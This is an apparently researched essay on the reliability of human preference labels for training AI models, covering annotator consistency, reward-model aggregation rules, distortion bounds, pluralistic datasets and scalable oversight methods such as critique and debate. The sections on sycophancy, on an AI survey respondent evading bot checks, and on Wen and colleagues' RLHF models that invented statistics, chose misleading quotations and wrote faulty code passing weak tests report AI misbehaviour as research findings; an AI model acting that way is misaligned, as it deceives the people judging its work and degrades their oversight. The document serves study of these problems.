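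The 44 cases also cannot show how common such changes are, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. The paper reports that 20% of similar pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, but its appendix gives 55% at the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the 20% figure involved identical replies. People may reasonably score different replies differently, so neither rate measures how often they change their minds.

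### What the filter removes

The paper's second dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody saw a prompt twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. On these pairs, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in other technical terms. That person may have firm views about sabotage but not know the technical details, such as what boron does in a reactor. If so, the remedy is to explain the prompt or find a better-informed annotator.

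Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points. But a developer who copied their method might discard good annotators.

The team first used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they calculated the variance of the person's scores and divided it by the variance they would expect from the same number of that person's scores picked at random. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency and split the annotators at the median.

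The low-ratio half gave scores 13.2 points higher than the other half. The overall mean lies midway between the halves, so dropping the high-ratio half shifts it by about 6.6 points. The team then simulated majority votes among five people. Keeping only the low-ratio half, as the filter does, flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and keeping only the high-ratio half flipped it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11, but the second set of flips comes from removing the people the filter is meant to keep. The paper also doesn't compare these results with those from a random half of the annotators, which would flip some verdicts too because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

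The larger problem is that the ratio measures how widely a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether the person changed their answers. Li and colleagues had a language model write those prompts at graded levels of harm, so a careful annotator's scores should vary.

Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. One annotator scores them 10, 30, 50, 75 and 95 for harmfulness, and another scores them 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95. If the variance expected from random prompts is 900 for both, the ratio of actual to expected variance is 1.03 for the first annotator and 0.02 for the second. The filter therefore drops the first annotator, even though they told the prompts apart while the second reacted to the topic. This could also explain why the "consistent" half gave higher scores, because someone who marks every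 prompt on a sensitive topic as harmful will have a low ratio and a high average. A model trained on the filtered labels might refuse to answer the worried parent.

The filter does not obviously exclude any one social group, since age, education and politics barely predicted people's ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Why people change their answers

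The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 on Americans who had answered the same policy questions at two-year intervals. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people stayed on the same side, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. For one question about the roles of government and private business, Converse concluded that a minority held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random.

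A developer who repeats a question once can measure how often answers change but can't tell why. If 13 in 20 people (65%) give the same answer both times, there are at least two possible explanations. Perhaps 30% of people never change their answer and the other 70% choose at random, so that half of them match their earlier answer by luck (30% + 35% = 65%). Or everyone may have a real preference but report it wrongly 23% of the time, which also gives 65%. Asking a third time doesn't distinguish the two, because both predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer all three times. After a fourth time, the first explanation predicts 38.8% and the second 36.1%, but it would take about 3,000 people to separate those figures reliably.

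More recent evidence suggests that a lack of preferences is not the main reason people change their answers. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, 23% of people changed their answer, about the same as in a 1948 survey. Rewriting four questions to follow best practice made no significant difference. Jenke and King attribute much of the variation to randomness in how people decide, which neither screening nor better forms would remove.

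Many of their questions were conjoint tasks, in which people choose between two described options and showed little fatigue over 30 rounds. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated tasks from eight published studies a few moments after people first answered them. People made the same choice 77% of the time on average. None of the 9,472 respondents in the project mentioned noticing a repeat. When people match their earlier choice 75% of the time, the formula that converts agreement into accuracy implies that 15% of choices go against the person's preference.

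The same people answered simpler questions more consistently. In one of the team's surveys, 97% named the same political party a week later, and 87% to 91% gave the same answer on a policy, compared with 79.5% for the conjoint tasks. So even people with firm opinions sometimes changed their answers when they had to weigh several features at once, as annotators do when they compare two long replies.

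An auditor should compare this self-agreement with the agreement between annotators. If annotators match their own earlier answers 77% of the time and each other's answers 73% of the time, most of their disagreement comes from individuals answering inconsistently, and there is little sign that they want different things. If they match their own answers 95% of the time and each other's 73% of the time, they probably want different things or understand the question differently.

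### Steady answers that contradict each other

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed that changing the form of a question can reverse people's preferences in a predictable direction. The researchers offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would accept to sell each bet.

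Among the students, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Carelessness should have produced reversals in both directions, but 144 students never made the opposite reversal, which is to choose the risky bet and put a higher price on the safe one. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money and had repeated chances to reconsider. They still made the predicted reversal on 32% of pairs and the opposite one on 5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but have no such starting point when they choose between bets.

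Scores and comparisons of model outputs could contradict each other in the same way. Annotators might consistently give poem A the higher score but choose poem B when comparing the two, and repeating each question wouldn't reveal the contradiction. The developer would have to collect both scores and comparisons for some of the same pairs, then decide which form is closer to the way people will use the model.

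### What a wavering answer is worth

Economists and psychologists who model choices statistically do not expect people to be consistent. They treat picking A over B 75% of the time as a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a score difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. They object that the model treats a weak preference the same way as an absent one, or one that depends on wording or order.

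Annotators who have no preference do limited damage as long as they answer at random. Suppose 60 annotators each pick answer A with probability 0.8, and 40 have no preference and flip coins. A then gets 68% of the votes. The score difference between the two answers falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still wins. The developer has paid for 40 useless labels and will underestimate how much people care, which can matter when the model has to trade one quality against another. If coin flips are common in judgments of humour and rare in judgments of rhyme, the reward model will give humour too little weight.

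Now suppose the 40 annotators without a preference all pick the longer answer, which is B. A then loses with 48% of the votes, although everyone who has a preference leans towards A.

### Why more labels do not fix a bias

If raters are right with probability p and err independently, the chance that a majority of 101 is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

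where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 101. When p is 0.6, the majority of 11 raters is right 75% of the time and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. When a long or flattering answer misleads people so that p is 0.4, the majority of 11 is right 25% of the time and the majority of 101 only 2%.

Noise has statistical remedies. Besides buying more labels, a developer can correct for its average effect. If a fraction τ of answers go against people's own preferences, Clayton and colleagues estimate the true share who prefer an option as

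true share = (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

When 60% of answers favour a warm reply and τ is 0.15, the corrected estimate is 64%. The correction assumes that mistakes are equally common among people who prefer either option. A bias towards warmth breaks that assumption, and the formula then enlarges the effect of the bias along with the rest of the gap from 50%.

To reduce a bias, the developer has to change what annotators see or do. It can give them the facts they need to check an answer, limit the length of answers, or hide the opinion that a flattering reply agrees with. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to keep replies to 50 words, partly so that length would not distort the ratings. Selecting annotators for consistency does not help, because someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time a question is repeated.

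### Length, confidence and agreement

Chatbot Arena began in 2024 to adjust its rankings for style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + βx)))

Here x is the difference in length between the answers and β is the weight voters give it. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold type. Length had the largest effect, and some models fell in the rankings after the adjustment. In April 2025 a chat-tuned version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, known for long and cheerful replies, reached second place. The public version later ranked 32nd.

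Long answers may also be better because they contain more, and this adjustment can remove credit for thoroughness along with the bias. To separate the two, the developer pads a copy of an answer with words that add no information, then shows the original to some annotators and the padded copy to others, each alongside the same competing answer. If the padded copy wins more often, annotators are rewarding length itself.

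In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive answers. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic analysed existing labels and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had preferred.

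Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such agreement on about 1,600 people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). When the AI took people's side in personal conflicts, they became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. These ratings may well have reflected what people liked at that moment, in which case they would count as genuine preferences by most of Ghafouri and colleagues' tests. Whether a developer should train on them depends on whether it wants to give people what they enjoy hearing or what they would want after reflection.

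A reward model can also have biases that its labels barely contain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined length, list-heavy structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (0.36). An auditor who finds that a model rambles should therefore test the reward model before blaming the annotators.

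### When a model of the judge beats the judge

Reward models can also improve on the people they learn from. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed the general effect in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality-test scores of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted their judgments from a weighted sum of the test scores, without using the real diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated 0.31.

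The formula gives the same answer to the same scores every time, so it leaves out the days when a psychologist was tired or distracted. If everything it leaves out is noise, then

judge's correlation with the truth = formula's correlation with the truth × correlation between judge and formula

If a formula correlates 0.5 with the truth and 0.8 with the judge it models, the judge should correlate 0.4 with the truth. The judge's correlation is higher if the part of their thinking that the formula leaves out contains some real insight.

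Much of the gain came from combining the right test scores consistently, and may not have depended on copying the psychologists' weights. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan later found that formulas using random weights with sensible signs reached 0.30 on the same data, and that equal weights reached 0.34. The psychologists' main contribution would then be knowing which scores mattered and in which direction.

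A reward model also averages out its annotators' noise, but this makes a bias worse. Suppose annotators pick the flattering answer 60% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. The reward model learns to always give flattery an extra 0.4 points. Training a language model for high scores then pushes it towards flattering everyone, although the annotators picked the plain answer 40% of the time.

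### Answers that people did not write

Some annotators get their labels from a chatbot. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model to write summaries when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and blocking copy and paste cut this by about half. Picking one of two poems takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer annotators may use a chatbot for it. But if 30% of the publisher's 20,000 human labels came from chatbots, the publisher would have paid $3,000 for labels that an AI labeller could supply for $60.

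Programs can also pose as annotators. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles and questions meant to catch machines by asking for things people can't easily do. Hidden seed questions with clear answers would probably not stop it either. A program that keeps a record of its earlier answers can pass any consistency test, so a developer who drops inconsistent annotators may raise the share of programs among the rest.

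It is less clear how often this happens. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), researchers at the recruitment site Prolific tested its authenticity checker on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, and it classified them all correctly. Even with a perfect score on 125 AI surveys, the checker could still miss about 2% of AI answers. The AI answers also came from only five systems, and Prolific has an interest in the result. Jenke and King also report evidence that severe contamination of their own online surveys is unlikely.

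People are an older source of false answers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes social networks where people swap ways of getting into paid surveys and trade worker accounts. Many answers that seemed to come from bots came from people abroad who knew little English. Checking who holds an account would catch some of these people, but not a qualified annotator who pastes each pair of responses into a chatbot.

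### Tests and what they cost

The costs below are for the publisher's 20,000 pairs at $0.50 per label, or $10,000 in total. They assume that a score costs as much as a comparison and that annotators earn $20 an hour for interviews.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show 5% of the pairs to the same annotator again, at least 20 items later | Answers that change for no reason | Steady biases and AI-written answers | $500 |
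| Swap left and right in half of these repeats | A habit of picking one side | Other shortcuts | None |
| Give each half of the annotators a different wording of the question | Answers that depend on wording | Shortcuts that work with both wordings | A few hours of writing |
| Collect separate scores for both poems in 500 pairs | Reversals between scores and choices | Biases common to both | $500 |
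| Make one poem in 400 pairs longer, surer or more flattering | A bias towards that feature | Biases nobody thought to test | $200 per feature |
| Interview 15 annotators for half an hour each | Different readings of words such as "helpful" | Shortcuts that people don't notice themselves taking | $150 and the interviewer's time |
| Block pasting, ask people not to use chatbots, and run the site's checker | Some AI-written answers | People who use a second device | Little |

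The repeated pairs are better for judging the whole dataset than for judging individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If a developer dismissed everyone who gave the same answer on 12 or fewer of 20 repeats, it would dismiss 7% of annotators whose true self-agreement rate is 77% and keep 42% of those whose true rate is only 60%. The 1,000 repeats measure average self-agreement to within about three percentage points. The developer can also break them down by subject to find the kinds of poem on which people have no settled preference.

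## Combining answers from people who want different things

The publisher's annotators may read carefully and answer consistently but still disagree, because some parents want neat rhymes and others want jokes. If the developer fits one reward model to all their labels, the fitting method combines their conflicting preferences by a rule that nobody at the publisher chose.

### Order without strength

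Suppose 60% of parents value poem A 1 point more than poem B, and the other 40% value B 5 points more than A. If everyone picks the poem they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But averaged over all parents, choosing A gains 0.6 points (0.6 × 1) and choosing B gains 2 points (0.4 × 5). A comparison records which poem a parent prefers but not by how much, so the labels would be the same if the majority cared a lot and the minority hardly at all.

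*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Training the chatbot on its users' comparisons makes it mention the grants less often. That saves most users a little reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford to go.

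How consistently people choose does reveal something about how strongly they prefer an answer. If parents follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these points as the score differences, the 60% who prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B pick it 99% of the time. A then gets 44% of the votes and loses. But if parents answered more decisively, as though every difference were twice as large, A would win again with 53%. The result depends on how consistently people choose for a given difference in points, which the developer doesn't know. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot in general show which answer has the highest average benefit.

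A developer could ask people how much they care, but if strong feelings counted for more, people would have a reason to exaggerate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average benefit is useful for measuring what comparisons miss, but not everyone will accept it as the goal.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

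Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard fitting ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival.

Fitting raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The fit is best when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates.

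This assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model scores all answers with one network, so changing one score changes others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that a model restricted in this way can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

Borda counts rank answers by average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. They can fail when some answers divide people more than others. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of readers value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value them at 0, 1 and 4. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and the medium one has an average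 of 1. Yet the medium summary comes first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others. Some people would call that a fair compromise. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The ranking also depends on which other answers the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different political groups valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 20% of the questions and the winner in 136 of them. Near-copies have a similar effect. If a model writes ten versions of one solemn poem, every other poem's score depends heavily on how it does against solemn poems. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer produced the answers as well as who judged them.

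Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote, whether it wins with 51% or unanimously.

### How far the result can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as distortion, which is the highest average benefit a single model could give everyone divided by the average benefit the trained model gives. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means people get, on average, half the benefit they could have had.

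Their bounds rest on four assumptions. Each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1. Each person follows their own Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number β, which is the same for everyone and measures how decisively they answer. The developer has unlimited comparisons, and the analysis looks at one prompt at a time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

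D(β) = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF has a distortion of at most D(β)². When β is large, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, D(β) | Upper limit for RLHF, D(β)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
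| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

Annotators who are right 84% of the time on pairs whose benefits differ by a third of the scale have a β of about 5. For them, a small version of the proof's construction shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are 100 poems. A fifth of parents value poem A at 1 and every other poem at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other poem at 0.1. When A is in the pair, the first group picks it 99% of the time and the rest pick it 38% of the time, so A is picked 50% of the time overall. Everyone is indifferent between any two other poems, so those pairs also split evenly. The labels therefore do not single out A, although its average benefit is 0.20 and every other poem's is 0.08.

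Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum, D(β). It looks for a model whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model, instead of assigning each answer a single score. If the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the resulting model gives each of the three answers some of the time.

RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when drift is limited. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which annotators mostly judge a kind of answer that the model hardly ever gives. They leave open whether the loss can be as bad when the compared answers come from the starting model, as they did for InstructGPT.

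All these figures are worst cases, and real preferences may lead to much less distortion. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison from each person, with the higher-rated coffee always winning. The theory gives no finite limit on distortion when answers are this decisive, but Nash learning had an average distortion of only 1.28 for whichever of six overlapping groups it served worst.

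### One answer each, or several

Anonymous labels cannot show whether an even split comes from two firm camps or from people who don't care. If people judge the same pair twice, the developer can tell. Suppose each person's lean runs from −1 (always picks B) to +1 (always picks A). Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that

variance of leans = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves)

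The variance in preferences between people can be estimated as twice the difference between how often annotators agree with themselves when asked again and how often they agree with each other. It is 1 when people split into two equal camps and always give the same answer. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, the variance is 0.08 when they agree with themselves 77% of the time and 0.44 when they do so 95% of the time. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer. The developer also needs a "no preference" button to find out how many people have no preference.

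Asking several people the same question can reveal camps on that question, but not what else the members of a camp have in common. Suppose half of parents want rhyme, and half accept dead pets. If each label comes from a different parent, the developer sees only two even splits. If each parent answers both questions, the developer can see whether the parents who want rhyme are the ones who object to dead pets. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of types in a population, under certain assumptions about how tastes are structured.

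*Preference Completion* (2015) assumes that everyone's tastes are combinations of the same r underlying dimensions. Predicting everyone's preferences among d₂ items from the answers of d₁ people then takes about r(1 + d₂/d₁) comparisons per person, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors that can be large. With three dimensions, 5,000 poems and 1,000 parents, the formula gives 18 comparisons per parent. With 10,000 parents it gives 4.5, because each parent's answers help predict the preferences of others with similar tastes.

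Several answers per person can make sense even for a developer who wants only the average. Answers from one person resemble each other, so they add less than answers from new people, but finding and training a new person costs money. If the answers of one person have correlation ρ, the most precise average for a given budget comes from asking each person

√((cost of adding a person / cost of a label) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

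questions. If adding a parent costs $10, a label costs $0.50 and ρ is 0.1 (invented figures), the best number is about 13. Asking each parent only one question would waste most of the budget on recruitment. Looking for groups is a reason to ask more than 13, and modelling individuals takes more still. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used hundreds of labels from each annotator to model how that person labels and explains.

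### Two datasets built to record disagreement

PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, covers many countries with a modest amount of data from each person. Participants first described their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. The team matched its British and American samples to the census and ran 33 smaller national studies. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and all participants spoke English. Participants spent 70 minutes each on average, and their pay came to about £16,000 in total.

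Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer countries and has more data from each person.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
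| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90 |

Because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, a difference between two people's ratings may come from their having asked different things. Community Alignment avoids this problem on its shared prompts, but ten people give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated share as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share and m is the number of people. If 60% of a population prefers an answer, the standard error is 15 percentage points with ten people, and lowering it to five points takes 96 people.

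Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person chose between answers selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and individual freedom or security. The average person was near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people in all four combinations of these values. A model adapted to a country's average would therefore still serve many people there badly.

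The 21 language models in the study were far more alike than the people. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. When the team drew four answers from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Annotators can't choose an answer they aren't shown, so more labels on such sets would not reveal who prefers traditional answers. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Models trained on these sets learned each value much better than models trained on ordinary sets, including PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 older models.

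### What to do with the disagreement

Averaging needs the least information. Anonymous labels are enough for a Borda ranking, while maximising the average benefit also requires some measure of how strong each preference is. The main objection is that a majority with little at stake can outvote people with a lot to lose, as in the Pell Grant example. A developer could instead try to protect the people who are worst off, but comparisons show only how a person's benefit differs between answers, not how well off that person is. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this limitation rules out everything except weighted averages. They call the choice of rule "a social and policy question", since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

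Another approach is to represent the disagreement instead of resolving it. This requires labels from several people on the same or similar prompts and a reward model that can give each reply a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. Judging each reply by the low end of its range cut this to 13% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. Scoring by the low end also gives any sizeable group something close to a veto. The developer could instead vary the answers in proportion to people's preferences, but then people will often get an answer that suits someone else.

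With personalisation, the model can tell that child the joke, if the developer knows who is asking. If accounts show which groups a user belongs to, one comparison per person is enough to learn what each group prefers. In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues' method adapted its choice to the groups and lowered the worst group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. Serving the four coffees equally often lowered it to 1.12, so no longer imposing the majority's taste accounted for much of the improvement. If the groups are unknown, a new user has to answer many questions before the model can adapt.

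The main objection to personalisation is that people may want things that are bad for them or for others. A model adapted to someone who likes agreement will side with that person in every quarrel. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

In deliberation, people try to agree on rules before anyone trains a model on their preferences. This requires proposals and reasons, which comparisons don't supply. Kirk and colleagues collected some of this material by having each participant write instructions for an AI model. They also asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting people's values averaged 54, and the ratings varied widely. Rules about accuracy should therefore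 be much easier to agree on than rules about values.

One objection to deliberation is that people's preferences still have to be combined. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining preferences, and that somebody still has to decide what happens when its principles conflict. Discussion also takes time, so few people can take part, and the most persuasive of them may sway the result.

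A developer can use different approaches for different subjects. The publisher could hold a discussion with parents about whether pets may die, let each family choose between rhymes and jokes, and average the labels on whether a line scans. It doesn't have to decide which approach to use before collecting labels, as long as it stores a pseudonymous identifier with each label so that it can later tell which answers came from the same parent.

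## Judging work that people cannot check unaided

A parent can read both goldfish poems in a minute and say which is better. Suppose the publisher then asks a model for a children's encyclopedia of animals containing 10,000 facts. At 20 words a fact, it would take about 13 hours to read and much longer to check. An annotator with one afternoon to compare two drafts will mostly compare their opening pages.

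Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise work too large or difficult for them to judge unaided. Most use AI to find the part of the work where a person's judgment matters most, so that the person can settle a large question with a short answer.

### More output for the same reading time

Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes an amended securities filing in which Anthropic said its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers read all the code in 2024 and still spend the same time reading, they can now read about 2.2% of it (1/45). If they spread that time over all the code instead, code that used to get an hour of review would get 80 seconds. An engineer who reads a random 2.2% has a 2.2% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once. The fault would have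 to occur 31 times for the engineer to have an even chance of seeing it.

This calculation probably overstates the problem. Reviewers never read everything, and AI-written code may be longer without containing more decisions. Anthropic's earlier figure for the second quarter, reported by The Decoder, was only eight times the 2024 level. Such a large jump in one quarter suggests the two figures measure different things. Even at eight times, engineers could read only an eighth of the code.

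*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The study also estimates how long people would need to read what their agents write in a week. At 250 words a minute, it would take 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). An engineer reading for 40 hours would get through 9% of it. Much of this text records intermediate steps that people don't need to read, but someone has to decide which parts can be skipped.

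The agents also spent 80% of the elapsed time in the company's Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They do not help people decide which request to answer first. One engineer in the study compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger.

### Convincing answers and short deadlines

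Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training models on the kind of approval that hurried people give. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

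The team trained the models on automatic rewards that imitated human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the team first observed the students, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore gave a program the full reward if it passed the two simplest tests available.

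| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

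Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. In the first row, evaluators' judgments after training were less accurate than coin tosses. For programs, the rise in errors cuts the information in a judgment from 0.10 bits to 0.005, if mistakes are equally likely in both directions. The students were still making an effort, since they spent slightly longer on each program after the models were trained (558 seconds instead of 540).

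The trained models invented statistics, chose misleading quotations and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the untrained ones sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained models' programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote.

These models were small by today's standards, and the reward for programs did not distinguish code that worked from code that only passed two easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the task and misled people far less often. The experiment is therefore evidence against training on hurried approval, not against reinforcement learning in general. Thorough hidden tests can help a developer avoid much of the problem, but nobody has such tests for legal advice or a plan for a school.

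Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that a model trained this way on mathematics problems wrote solutions that people had more trouble checking. When they also rewarded the model for convincing a smaller model trained to reject false solutions, people with limited time became better at checking its work.

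### Making the question smaller

In critique, an AI critic reads the work and points to possible flaws. A critic of the encyclopedia might report that the article on goldfish says they have a three-second memory, which is a myth. The annotator then has to check one sentence instead of 10,000. False alarms waste the annotator's time, and the critic won't alert the annotator to flaws it misses.

Decomposition splits the work into parts that are easy to judge. The publisher could give each article to a different checker and combine their verdicts. But this does not reduce the number of judgments, and mistakes add up. If checkers judge each fact correctly 99.99% of the time, there is only a 37% chance that they get all 10,000 facts right. The publisher could use AI for most of the checking and have people check a sample, but if only one fact is false, a random sample of 100 has just a 1% chance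 of including it.

Debate uses an opponent to decide what the person should check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A version with repeated splitting works like this:

1. Model A claims that the encyclopedia contains no false facts. It splits this into ten claims, one for each part of the book.
2. Model B picks the part where it thinks there is a mistake.
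3. A splits that part into ten chapters and B picks one. They do the same with the chapter's ten articles, and then with the article's ten facts.
4. A person checks the one fact that B has picked. If it is true, A wins, and if it is false, B wins.

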